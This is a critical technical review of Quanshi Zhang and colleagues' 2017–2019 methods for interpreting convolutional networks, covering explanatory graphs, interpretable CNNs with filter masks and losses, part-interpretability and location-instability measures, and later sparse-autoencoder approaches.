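# Quanshi Zhang's early work on interpretable convolutional networks, 2017 to 2019

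## What a filter detects: the problem, the measures and the 2018 survey

Between 2017 and 2019, the computer vision researcher Quanshi Zhang and several colleagues published a series of methods for explaining how neural networks classify images. The methods explain a classification in terms of object parts. For example, a network labels a picture "cat" because some of its internal detectors responded to a head and others to a paw. The work belongs to interpretability research, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Three methods are central to it. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) describes how to map the parts that activate the detectors of an already trained network. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) describes how to train detectors so that each responds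 to one part. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes how to estimate how much each part contributed to a prediction.

According to the biography *Quanshi Zhang*, Zhang began this work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), as a postdoctoral researcher under Song-Chun Zhu from 2014. Ying Nian Wu, also at UCLA, co-wrote the papers on all three methods. The graph and interpretable-CNN papers list UCLA affiliations, as does Zhang and Zhu's review of the field, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), revised on 28 January 2018. Zhang's slides for a talk on 16 January 2019, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, list Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead, as does the February 2019 version of the decision-tree paper, so Zhang moved between those two January dates. The university's John Hopcroft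 Center page, *Quanshi Zhang*, describes Zhang as a tenure-track associate professor leading a group on explainable AI.

### Filters, feature maps and the mixing problem

Zhang's early work is on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard tool for image recognition. A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains many filters, which are small blocks of learned numbers, often three positions wide and three high. The network slides each filter over the layer's input. At every position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the input numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the input there resembles the filter's pattern. A step called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image.

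Filters in the first layer take pixels as input and mostly detect edges and colors. Filters in the second layer take the first layer's feature maps as input and can combine edges into simple shapes. Each later layer builds on the previous one in the same way. AlexNet, a 2012 network that recurs throughout this work, has five convolutional layers, with 256 filters in the last. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers.

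The fully connected layers, three in both networks, come after the top convolutional layer. Each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, rather than sliding across them, and the final sums are the category scores. The top convolutional layer is therefore the last one whose outputs can be matched to places in the picture. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on it because filters in high layers are more likely to respond to object parts, whereas those in low layers mostly respond to textures.

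A filter's response can be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cat whose head and leg may both activate the same high-layer filter. The explanatory-graph paper uses the head and neck of a horse. Someone who learns that such a filter raised the score for "cat" still does not know which part of the cat activated it.

Zhang's papers treat it as normal for a high-layer filter to respond to a mixture of patterns. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an influential study from MIT, suggests somewhat less mixing. It showed human raters the image patches that most strongly activated each filter of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. For 194 of the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer, the raters agreed that an earlier, human-written description fitted most of the patches. Zhang and colleagues object that Bau's automated scoring considers only the top 0.5%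 of a filter's activations, so a filter with several patterns may show only one of them. The two positions are compatible, because a filter can respond strongly to one pattern and more weakly to others. How much the weaker responses matter to the classification remains an open question.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are the right thing to examine. They replaced the outputs of the 256 filters with random mixtures of those outputs, using a rotation of the layer's coordinates. The number of distinct human concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%, even though the network's predictions stay exactly the same if a following layer reverses the rotation. This shows that individual filters match concepts better than arbitrary combinations do, and that two networks can be equally accurate while one is far easier to interpret.

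### Two measures of a filter's clarity

To say that one network's filters are clearer than another's, Zhang and colleagues needed numbers, and they used two.

Part interpretability is the rate at which a filter's active region matches an annotated part. For a filter $f$, one collects its responses at all positions in all test images and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. One then scales the surviving positions up to the size of the image, which gives an active region $A$ on each image $I$. If annotators have outlined part $k$ as the region $B$, the agreement between the two is their intersection-over-union,

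$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B},$$

which is 1 for regions that coincide and 0 for regions that do not touch. A value above 0.2 counts as a match. Let $P_{f,k}$ be the share of images containing part $k$ in which the filter matches it. The filter's part interpretability is the rate for its best part, $P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$.

This adapts the measure in *Network Dissection*, changing more than the threshold. Bau and colleagues divide the total overlap across the whole dataset by the total union, and call the filter a detector if this ratio exceeds 0.04. Zhang and colleagues test each image separately, then count the images that pass. They defend their threshold of 0.2 as the stricter standard that object parts require, compared with colors and textures, but the two thresholds apply to different quantities and cannot be compared directly. The 2018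 survey incorrectly describes Bau's measure as a per-image test. On one of the test datasets, the filters of four ordinary networks, each trained to recognize a single animal category, had average scores between 0.257 and 0.495.

The measure can give a perfect score to a filter that detects two different parts, which is awkward given the problem it is supposed to track. Suppose a filter's active region exactly covers a cat's head and an equally large leg in every picture. Its intersection-over-union with each is 0.5, above the 0.2 threshold, so it matches both every time and scores 1. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter may match several parts in one image, but the score doesn't show this because it is the maximum across parts. The measure can also score a filter too low. A filter that reliably finds one eye may fail because the annotation merges the eyes into a much larger "head" region,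 and a filter for a region that nobody outlined has nothing to match.

The second measure, location instability, gets around the need for a name. If a filter always finds the shoulder, then the distance from its strongest response to the head should be much the same in every picture, whether or not anyone has annotated shoulders. Let $\hat{p}$ be the image position of the filter's strongest response and $p_k$ the position of an annotated landmark, in an image of width $w$ and height $h$. Then

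$$d_I(p_k,\hat{p}) = \frac{\|p_k - \hat{p}\|}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}, \qquad D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\mathrm{var}_I\,[d_I(p_k,\hat{p})]}.$$

$D_{f,k}$ is the standard deviation, across images, of the distance to the landmark as a fraction of the image diagonal. A layer's score is the average of $D_{f,k}$ over landmarks and filters, and lower is better. Because no landmark is visible in every image, the interpretable-CNN paper uses only the 100 images with the strongest responses for each filter and landmark.

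In four images of 300 by 400 pixels, each with a diagonal of 500 pixels, one filter might fire 100, 110, 90 and 100 pixels from the center of the head. As fractions of the diagonal, these distances are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A second filter might fire on the head in some images and a hind leg in others, at distances of 10, 240, 20 and 230 pixels from the same point. These are 0.02, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.46 of the diagonal, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The ordinary networks in Zhang and colleagues' single-category tests averaged between 0.137 and 0.150.

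Location instability penalizes a filter that switches parts from picture to picture, so it suits the mixing problem better than the other measure. But it uses only the strongest response, so it misses a second, weaker one on another part. It also ignores direction, so a filter that fired anywhere on a circle around the head would look perfectly stable relative to the head, though using several landmarks mostly rules this out. When an animal stretches its neck, the distance from head to shoulder changes, so a filter that always follows the shoulder would look less stable than it is. A filter that always fired in the middle of the frame might also look fairly stable, because the experimenters cropped the pictures to the animal.

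The most important limitation of both measures is that they show where a filter responds, but not how the fully connected layers use the response. A filter could follow the head in every image and barely affect the category score, while a filter that scores badly on both measures could determine the classification. Finding out whether a network uses a part requires tracing the part's contribution to the output, or changing the part and checking how the output changes.

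### The test images

Both measures need images with labelled parts, which few datasets had in 2017. Zhang and colleagues used three that did, all of animals, because animal parts bend and change shape, which makes them hard to locate.

| Dataset | Animals | Part annotations | Landmarks for location instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | 30 categories | boxes around heads and legs | head, front legs |
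| Pascal VOC Part | 6 categories: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep | pixel-level outlines of parts | head, neck, torso |
| CUB200-2011 | about 11,800 images of 200 bird species, treated as one category | center points of 15 landmarks | head, back, tail |

The papers add these up to 37 animal categories, but that total counts some animals more than once, because all six Pascal animals also appear among the thirty in the first dataset and birds appear in all three. These datasets give little evidence of how the methods would handle furniture or street scenes, where objects of one category may have less similar layouts.

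### The field as Zhang and Zhu saw it

Zhang and Zhu say in their survey that there are six research directions, but they list only five. The oldest is visualization, which means synthesizing the image that would most strongly activate a given unit or turning feature maps back into images. The second is diagnosis, which includes finding the image regions behind a prediction, tiny perturbations that change a prediction, and biases that a network has learned from its training data. The other three are methods that convert a trained network into a graph or tree, networks built to be interpretable from the start, and what Zhang and Zhu call "middle-to-end" learning. The sixth may be measures of interpretability, which have their own section.

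Zhang and his colleagues' argument that this problem matters rests largely on a lipstick detector. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained AlexNet on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. When they masked the mouth or pasted in a different one on two faces, the lipstick score barely changed. The network was relying on other features of the face, such as the eyes, which presumably went along with lipstick in the training photographs. Test photographs from the same collection would have the same bias, so a good test score would not rule out this problem.

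The study's main contribution is a way to search for such problems without test images. For each training image, the method approximates an attribute's score as a weighted sum of the activations in a convolutional layer and keeps only the activations that matter most. If two attributes have similar weights, the network is using similar evidence for both. People then label pairs of attributes by whether they should be related. For CelebA, they labeled 597 pairs, most of them "not related". The method flags attributes whose measured relationships differ from what is typical for pairs with the same label.

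Lipstick was among the four most biased attributes by this test, even though the network's error rate on it was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1%. The flagged conflicts also predicted failures. On test images showing the five worst combinations of attributes, accuracy averaged 40%, compared with 74% on ordinary images. A simpler method, based only on how often labels occur together, found combinations on which accuracy fell by about 14 points instead of 34. On a second dataset, of scenes, the advantage was only two or three points.

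Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that not every flagged relationship is a mistake. Rosy cheeks, for example, are indirect but not absurd evidence of lipstick. They also compute the norm for each label from the network's own behavior, assuming the network has learned most pairs well. A bias affecting most of the attributes would therefore shift the norm and might go undetected.

### Learning from a few annotations

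Zhang and Zhu's practical goal was middle-to-end learning. Ordinary "end-to-end" training needs many examples of inputs and correct outputs to adjust a whole network. If people could identify the useful patterns already present in a trained network's middle layers, they could assemble a detector for a new part from those patterns with a handful of annotations. In one version the survey reviews, a person checks the patterns found for a part and deletes the wrong ones.

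*Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents the more developed version, which organizes the patterns in an And-Or graph, a hierarchy in which AND nodes combine components and OR nodes choose between alternatives. At the top, an OR node for "head" chooses among templates, such as a head in profile or from the front. Each template is an AND node that combines smaller patterns in a spatial arrangement. Each smaller pattern is an OR node that chooses among nearby units of a feature map, because the pattern may shift a little from image to image. To find a head in a new picture, the program scores the units and works upward. An OR node takes the score of its best child, and an AND node adds its children's scores and a term for how well their positions fit together.

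A person helps grow the graph by answering questions about selected images. The program uses the current graph to look for the part in every unannotated image, then picks the image whose annotation should most improve the fit across the whole collection. This favors images that the graph explains badly and that resemble many others. The person answers that the detection is right, that the template is right but the location is wrong, that both are wrong, that the part needs a new template, or that the part is absent. Where something needs correcting, the person also marks the part, and the program refines a branch of the graph or adds one without changing the CNN's weights.

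The main result, which the survey repeats, is performance similar to or better than that of Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, with about 1/6 to 1/3 of the part annotations. (The results section of the original paper gives 1/6 to 1/2.) On the bird images, for example, the average error in locating the part was 0.063 of the object's diagonal with 10 annotations, against 0.199 for Fast R-CNN with 60. Choosing annotations by questioning also reduced the error. An And-Or graph built from 20 annotations chosen this way had an error of 0.043, against 0.108 for one built from 20 randomly chosen annotations.

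The saving was smaller elsewhere. Across the 30 ILSVRC categories, the method had a slightly larger error with 10 annotations than Fast R-CNN had with 30 (0.113 against 0.105), and it needed 20 to do better. Zhang and colleagues also combined their method with Fast R-CNN on a stricter test, which counts a part as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half. The combination found 33% of parts with 10 annotations and 47% with 20, while Fast R-CNN alone found 46% with 30. The method also required human work beyond the annotations, since a person had to answer 112 questions to obtain those 20 bird annotations. A follow-up, *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018), kept the approach and the premise that different parts may activate one filter.

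### How much of the field the survey covers

Ten of the survey's 47 references list Zhang or Zhu as an author. That share is not excessive for two active researchers, but their own work takes up more of the text than it suggests. Every method in the section on graphs and trees is theirs, as are both examples of middle-to-end learning and one of the two measures of interpretability. Fifteen of the sixteen figures illustrate their papers, while other people's methods tend to get a sentence each. The survey is best read as an account of their research program, with a literature review attached. It is useful for that purpose because it is clearer than the individual papers about how the parts of the program were meant to fit together.

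Two years later, *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) offered a wider classification of the field. It separates post-hoc explanation of existing networks, with seven subclasses, from the building of interpretable ones, with two. It places the main publications from Zhang and Zhu's review in three of the nine subclasses: feature analysis, saliency (finding the input regions that matter) and proxies (simpler models that imitate the network). This is a little ungenerous, because the interpretable CNN surely belongs with the networks built to be interpretable. Still, the scheme also includes explanation by example, explanation in words and mathematical theory, which Zhang and Zhu do not treat as directions of research.

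The larger difference is that Fan and colleagues doubt the explanations more than Zhang and Zhu do. Fan and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation is always somewhat unfaithful to the network, often in ways nobody can see, and they report tests in which some saliency methods produced much the same picture regardless of the model or data. Zhang and Zhu raise the issue for only one visualization technique. Zhang had moved toward the more skeptical view by the January 2019 talk. In the slides, he set the goal of explaining most of the information in a network, perhaps 70% to 90%, and conceded that nobody will ever accurately explain all of it.

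Zhang and Zhu predicted that middle-to-end learning would remain a fundamental direction, that people would debug networks at the level of meaningful parts, and that it might become possible to merge many CNNs into one universal network. The first prediction looks doubtful. Fan and colleagues' 2020 scheme had no class for middle-to-end learning, and Zhang's 2025 papers in the dblp bibliography include work on attribution, interactions in neural networks, and hallucinations in diffusion models, a type of image generator.

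## Explanatory graphs: separating the parts mixed in a trained network's filters

An explanatory graph maps the object parts that activate the filters of a trained CNN. Zhang and colleagues designed it to show how many patterns activate each filter, which patterns occur together, and where they lie relative to one another. Building the graph doesn't change the network. It requires images cropped to the object, but no part labels.

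Each layer of the graph corresponds to one convolutional layer of the network. Each node represents a part pattern, one of the several object parts that can activate the same filter. A filter that responds to both a horse's head and its neck should get a node for each. Edges connect a node to nodes in the layer above and record the usual distance and direction between the two patterns.

### Telling parts apart by position

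A feature map usually has several peaks, some from parts of the animal and others from textures or the background. To tell them apart without labels, Zhang and colleagues assume that a peak marks a real part if it keeps a stable position relative to peaks in the layer above. A horse's ear and face move around the picture together, whereas a clump of grass can be anywhere relative to them.

This assumption is sensible, but it concerns geometry rather than meaning. A patch of fur that always lies just behind the shoulder would count as a part, and a tail that swings from side to side might not.

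The method turns the assumption into a probability model. It treats a feature map as a scatter of points, where a response of strength $f_x$ at position $p_x$ counts as $F(x) = \max\{f_x, 0\}$ points at that position. A mixture model then explains the scatter by supposing that each point came from one of several sources. For a filter with $N$ part patterns, the sources are those patterns plus a noise component, all equally likely in advance. The probability of the whole feature map is

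$$P(X) = \prod_x \left[\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(\sum_{V} P(p_x \mid V) + P(p_x \mid \text{noise})\Big)\right]^{F(x)}.$$

The noise term has the same small value everywhere, so it accounts for peaks that are far from where any pattern should be.

Where a pattern should be depends on its neighbors in the layer above. Let $\mu_V$ be the usual position of node $V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ the usual position of a neighbor $V'$. If the neighbor turns up at $p_{V'}$ in a particular image, the node should have shifted by the same amount. With $M$ neighbors, forming the set $E_V$, the model is

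$$P(p_x \mid V) \propto \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}\big(p_x \mid \mu_V - \mu_{V'} + p_{V'},\ \sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and $\sigma_{V'}$ measures how much the displacement varies between images.

Suppose a node's usual position is (112, 128) and its neighbor's is (100, 120). In a new image the neighbor is at (110, 130), a shift of 10 pixels in each direction, so the node's expected position is (122, 138). A peak at (120, 140) is under 3 pixels from there and fits well, while one at (50, 60) is over 100 pixels away. If the typical spread is 10 pixels, the bell curve is at 96% of its full height at the first peak and practically zero at the second.

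When a node has several neighbors, its expected position is its usual position plus a weighted average of their shifts, with more weight on steadier neighbors. If a second, equally steady neighbor had shifted by (14, 6), the average shift would be (12, 8) and the expected position (124, 136).

### Fitting the graph

The algorithm works from the top layer down, because each layer's positions depend on those found in the layer above. For each layer, it starts with random usual positions and repeats two steps twenty times. It calculates the probability that each pattern produced each point, then moves each pattern's usual position toward the points that the pattern probably produced. This is a standard technique called expectation-maximization. Finally, the algorithm greedily picks 15 neighbors for each node from the layer above, choosing those that make the observed feature maps most probable.

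The top layer has no layer above it, so the expected position of a top-layer node is a fixed point in the cropped picture. The expected positions in every lower layer depend on the top layer. If cats face left in some pictures and right in others, a single top-layer node cannot match the head in both positions, so the filter would need one node for each.

Once the graph is complete, the program can use it to find a part in a new image. For each node, it multiplies the filter's response at every position by the position term and picks the position with the highest product. A weak peak where the part is expected can therefore score higher than a strong peak elsewhere, so the method covers the weaker activations that Bau and colleagues' 0.5% cutoff excludes.

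Zhang and colleagues built the graph for VGG-16 from its ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers, which have 512 filters each. They assigned 40 patterns to each filter in the lower two layers and 20 to each filter in the upper two, giving 61,440 nodes in total. They also built three-layer graphs for two residual networks, a deeper kind of CNN, with 50 and 152 layers, and for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to generate images.

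The researchers chose these pattern counts and used the same count for every filter in a layer. The graph therefore doesn't show how many patterns activate a filter, which was the first of the three questions. A filter that responded only to eyes would still get 20 or 40 nodes, and the procedure doesn't merge the duplicates.

### Are the nodes clearer than the filters?

Zhang and colleagues tested the nodes of four networks trained on the bird dataset. The first test measured how consistently each node responded to the same part. For each node, the researchers took the highest-scoring images that together made up about 30% of the node's total score, and asked raters how many showed the same part. They did the same for ordinary filters, using either the whole feature map or only its highest peak. The nodes responded to the same part more consistently than the filters did. But because the test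 covers only the top 30% of the score, it reveals little about what a node does when it responds weakly, which is a milder form of the fault that the group found in Bau's measure.

The second test used location instability, the variation in a detector's distance from annotated landmarks (lower is better).

| Network | Ordinary filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
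| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |

These differences are large, but there are two reasons to discount them. The first is that the method optimizes something close to what the test measures. Fitting favors nodes that keep stable positions relative to other nodes, and ultimately relative to fixed points in the cropped picture. Nodes then score well on the test if their positions are stable relative to the head, back and tail. A detector that ignored the image and always pointed to the same spot in the crop might also score fairly well. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a detector, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from recognizing parts and how much from the position term alone.

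The other reason is that the selection favored nodes. The researchers compared the 500 highest-scoring nodes with the 500 most strongly activated filters. For VGG-16, 500 nodes are the top 0.8% of the graph, while 500 filters are at least 12% of the pool, because the whole network has only 4,224 convolutional filters. The ranking also favors stable nodes, because a node's score includes how well its position fits. A fairer comparison would have taken the same fraction of each pool, or the best node from each filter.

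Despite both points, the nodes may still be clearer than the filters. If a filter responds sometimes to the head and sometimes to the leg, restricting it to one region will make it more consistent, which is a real separation. The size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### Finding heads from three annotations

The third experiment is better evidence because it tests the nodes on a task they weren't fitted to do. Zhang and colleagues marked the head in three pictures of each kind of animal and used the graph to find heads in new pictures. Each marked head became a template in an And-Or graph, a hierarchy of combinations and alternatives that the group had used in its earlier question-answering work. The program attached to each template the nodes that scored highest near the marked head, and recorded how far each node was from the head's center. In a new picture, each attached node produced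 an estimate of the head's center, and the program averaged the estimates.

The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true centers, scaled by the size of the object.

| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Group's earlier And-Or graph | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 | 0.0862 | 0.0915 | 0.2333 |
| Pascal VOC Part | 0.1765 | 0.1767 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | 0.1250 | 0.1344 | 0.184 |

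In slides from January 2019, Zhang summarized the result as a reduction of one to two thirds in localization errors. Compared with the best other method, the reductions were 63% for the birds, 32% for ILSVRC and 28% for Pascal, so "one third" slightly overstates the two smaller reductions. Fast R-CNN did worse than the best other method on all three datasets, which isn't surprising, since a large detector has many weights to adjust and it had only three examples.

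The paper's claim to have outperformed every competitor is true of the averages but not of every animal. On Pascal's cows, the graph's error was 0.258, and five other methods had lower errors, the lowest being 0.220. On ILSVRC, at least one other method did better than the graph for turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos and elephants.

The middle column of the table shows results for the group's earlier And-Or graph, which used the part annotations to pick out useful units directly, with no explanatory graph. It came within 6% to 7% of the new method on two datasets and practically tied on the third. Most of the advantage over other people's methods therefore seems to come from what the group's two methods share, such as combining many units and their positions. The explanatory graph also finds patterns without part labels, so one graph can be used for any part that someone later wants to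 locate. This is useful, but a more modest achievement than the comparison with Fast R-CNN suggests.

It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about individual nodes. Each template used about 6,100 nodes, equal to 10% of the graph, for the birds and ILSVRC, and about 24,600, or 40%, for Pascal. The paper gives no reason for the difference. An average over thousands of nodes can be accurate even when most of them are unreliable, provided that their errors aren't all in the same direction. An explanation made up of 6,100 nodes would also be too large for anyone to read.

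*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, includes a stricter test that counts a head as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half. By this standard, the graph found 20.3% of heads on Pascal, against 15.5% for the best competitor, and 39.1% on ILSVRC, against 31.9%. Even the graph missed most of the heads on both datasets, which the small distances in the table could obscure.

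Zhang and colleagues' method estimates only the center of a part and doesn't model its size, which they say let detection methods win "in very few cases". The explanation is plausible, but "very few" understates how often their method lost, since by their own figures at least one competitor did better on three of the six Pascal animals and twelve of the thirty in ILSVRC.

### What the graph leaves out

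Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of the network and say that it remains difficult to separate textures from the filters. The graph treats a texture as noise unless it keeps a stable position. This is a serious omission in an account of what a network has learned, because a classifier can recognize a tiger by its stripes as easily as by its ears. In the January 2019 slides, Zhang imagined an explanation in which 83% of a network's information represents object parts, 7% represents textures and 10% cannot be interpreted, but an explanatory graph does not provide such percentages.

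The graph also does not show which parts matter to the classification. Zhang and colleagues compared heat maps of the nodes with those from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a chosen output. Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts of the animal, while the nodes covered the whole animal fairly evenly. The researchers present this even coverage as an advantage. It is useful for taking an inventory of what the network can detect, but a drawback for anyone trying to find out why the network answered "cat".

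To visualize what the graph captures, Zhang and his colleagues kept only the activations assigned to the top 10% of nodes, set all the others to zero, and passed the result to a second network that generates images from feature maps. The generated images preserved the animal and lost most of the background, but the extended paper warns that such generators cannot guarantee a faithful picture of what the original network represents. Passing the same filtered activations through the rest of the classifier would have shown directly whether the parts in the graph were enough to recognize the animal.

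The group later explained that it had tested the graph on locating parts rather than recognizing objects because the fully connected layers use textures as well as parts, so a graph of parts alone could hardly match the original network. That is a good reason to expect lower accuracy, but the test would still have been useful, because the drop in accuracy would have measured how much the classifier relies on what the graph omits. The group also tried choosing each node's position by multiplying the activation by its effect on the class score, which ties the graph somewhat more closely to the network's decision.

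Zhang's laboratory addressed the missing question in separate work. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2019), Chen, Ren and colleagues also explain a network after training, but they aim to explain the reasoning behind each prediction quantitatively. They argue that this is a more trustworthy way to diagnose a network than showing qualitatively which pixels matter.

### Sparse autoencoders and other later methods

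Researchers now usually call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for both cellphones and rulers. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), a leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that networks learn to represent more concepts than they have units, so concepts have to share units.

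A common tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activations of the one under study. It converts a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructs $h$ from them. In the version that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes, training minimizes

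$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes lost information. The second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

For example, suppose unit 1 fires for both cellphones and rulers, unit 2 only for cellphones, and unit 3 only for rulers. A cellphone produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a ruler (1, 0, 1). These combinations distinguish the two objects even though unit 1 alone does not, so the autoencoder can learn one feature for each combination.

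Like explanatory graphs, sparse autoencoders leave the original network unchanged, need no labels for the concepts they find, and require someone to choose the number of patterns in advance. But an explanatory graph separates a filter's patterns by where they occur, while an autoencoder separates them by which other units are active at the same time. Position works well for separating a cat's head from its leg, because they are in different places. It would help much less with cellphones and rulers, since either might lie in the middle of a desk.

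Because an autoencoder must reconstruct the activations, it also addresses the problem of omissions. Treating a texture as noise increases the reconstruction error, which measures how much the autoencoder has missed. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* notes that autoencoders have captured both parts and textures in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It also describes features with no particular location in the image, and warns that the usual way of explaining a feature, by looking at the images that activate it most, may fail for these. An explanatory graph could not represent such a feature, since every node has a position by construction.

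The biggest advance is that researchers can change a feature and observe the effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the experimenters altered a single autoencoder unit in the image-processing part of the system and left the language model that writes the answers untouched. The answers changed to include or omit the corresponding concept. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* proposes using such interventions to work out what a feature means, because top-ranked images provide only correlational evidence. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for their nodes was almost all correlational.

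Work on convolutional networks continues too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes inserting extra layers into a CNN to split its polysemantic channels into monosemantic ones. The goal is the same as the explanatory graph's, but the separated patterns are inside the network, where later layers can use them. *DUNE* (2026) aims to separate polysemantic neurons without losing predictive performance.

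Even with the newer methods, it is unclear whether there is one correct way to divide a mixed unit. *DUNE* cites a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Explanatory graphs may have the same weakness because fitting starts from random positions. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether a second run would produce the same nodes.

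## Interpretable CNNs: training each filter to detect one object part

The interpretable CNN is meant to prevent a filter's responses from becoming mixed, whereas an explanatory graph sorts out the mixed responses after training. Zhang and colleagues changed the top of an ordinary network so that each filter there would respond only to one part of one category, such as a cat's head. Like an ordinary network, it is trained on pictures with category labels and no part labels.

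The change adds a mask, which blocks some of a filter's responses, and a filter loss, which is an extra training penalty. Both use the same set of templates.

### Templates and the mask

Suppose a filter's feature map $x$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. A template is a grid of the same size that describes the ideal feature map when the part lies at a given position. Each filter has $n^2$ positive templates, one per position, and one negative template for images without the part. The positive template for position $\mu$ has the entries

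$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\ -1\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts the steps along rows and columns, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Every entry of the negative template is $-\tau$.

In VGG-16, the top layer's feature maps are 14 by 14, so each filter has 196 positive templates. With $\beta = 4$, the weights are:

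| Steps from the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | $\tau$ | $0.71\tau$ | $0.43\tau$ | $0.14\tau$ | $-0.14\tau$ | $-0.43\tau$ | $-0.71\tau$ | $-\tau$ |

When an image passes through the network, the program finds the position $\hat\mu$ of the filter's strongest response and uses the template for that position as a mask. It multiplies the feature map by the template, entry by entry, and sets negative results to zero:

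$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max\{x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0\}.$$

The mask removes every activation four or more steps from the peak, which leaves at most 25 of the 196 positions. If a filter responds to a cat's head with strength 10 and to a leg six steps away with strength 8, the later layers receive only the head response. In both training and testing, the mask always uses a positive template, even for images of other categories, because the category of a test image isn't known in advance.

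### The filter loss

The mask hides the response to the leg but doesn't directly penalize the filter for producing it. The filter loss does. It is minus the mutual information between the filter's feature maps $\mathbf{X}$ and the templates $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -MI(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = -\sum_{x,T} p(x,T)\,\log \frac{p(x,T)}{p(x)\,p(T)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it is high if the feature map makes clear which template it fits. The joint probability $p(x,T)$ is the template's prior probability $p(T)$ times the fit, which is

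$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big),$$

where $Z_T$ scales the values so that they sum to 1 over the training images. Responses near the template's peak improve the fit, and distant ones worsen it because the weights there are negative. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, all 197 templates are equally likely in advance.

The loss splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H_{\text{category}} + H_{\text{location}}.$$

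$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(\mathbf{T})$ depends only on the prior probabilities of the templates, so it is constant. $H_{\text{category}}$ is the uncertainty about whether a feature map fits the positive templates as a group or the negative one. It is low when the filter clearly responds to one category and not to others. $H_{\text{location}}$ is the uncertainty about which positive template fits, averaged over the images with more weight on those that fit the positive templates. Minimizing it favors a single location. For one image, this entropy is 0 if only one location fits and about 0.69 if two fit equally well.

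The method assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most on average. The loss then pulls the filter's feature map toward the positive template at the map's current peak for images of that category, and toward the negative template for all other images. A filter that initially responds slightly more to cats than to dogs therefore becomes a cat filter.

Training reinforces whichever region already activates the filter most, rather than a part chosen in advance. The loss encourages a filter to activate at one location per image but doesn't compare what is at those locations across images, so a filter that fired only on the head in one picture and only on a leg in the next could satisfy it. The loss also doesn't push different filters toward different parts.

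### Interpretability and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-16 and two smaller related networks, VGG-M and VGG-S. They made every filter in the top convolutional layer interpretable and added a second interpretable layer above it. For networks that each recognize a single animal category, the table shows part interpretability (higher is better) on the Pascal images and location instability (lower is better) on ILSVRC.

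| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, interpretable | Location instability, ordinary | Location instability, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.146 | 0.091 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.144 | 0.085 |
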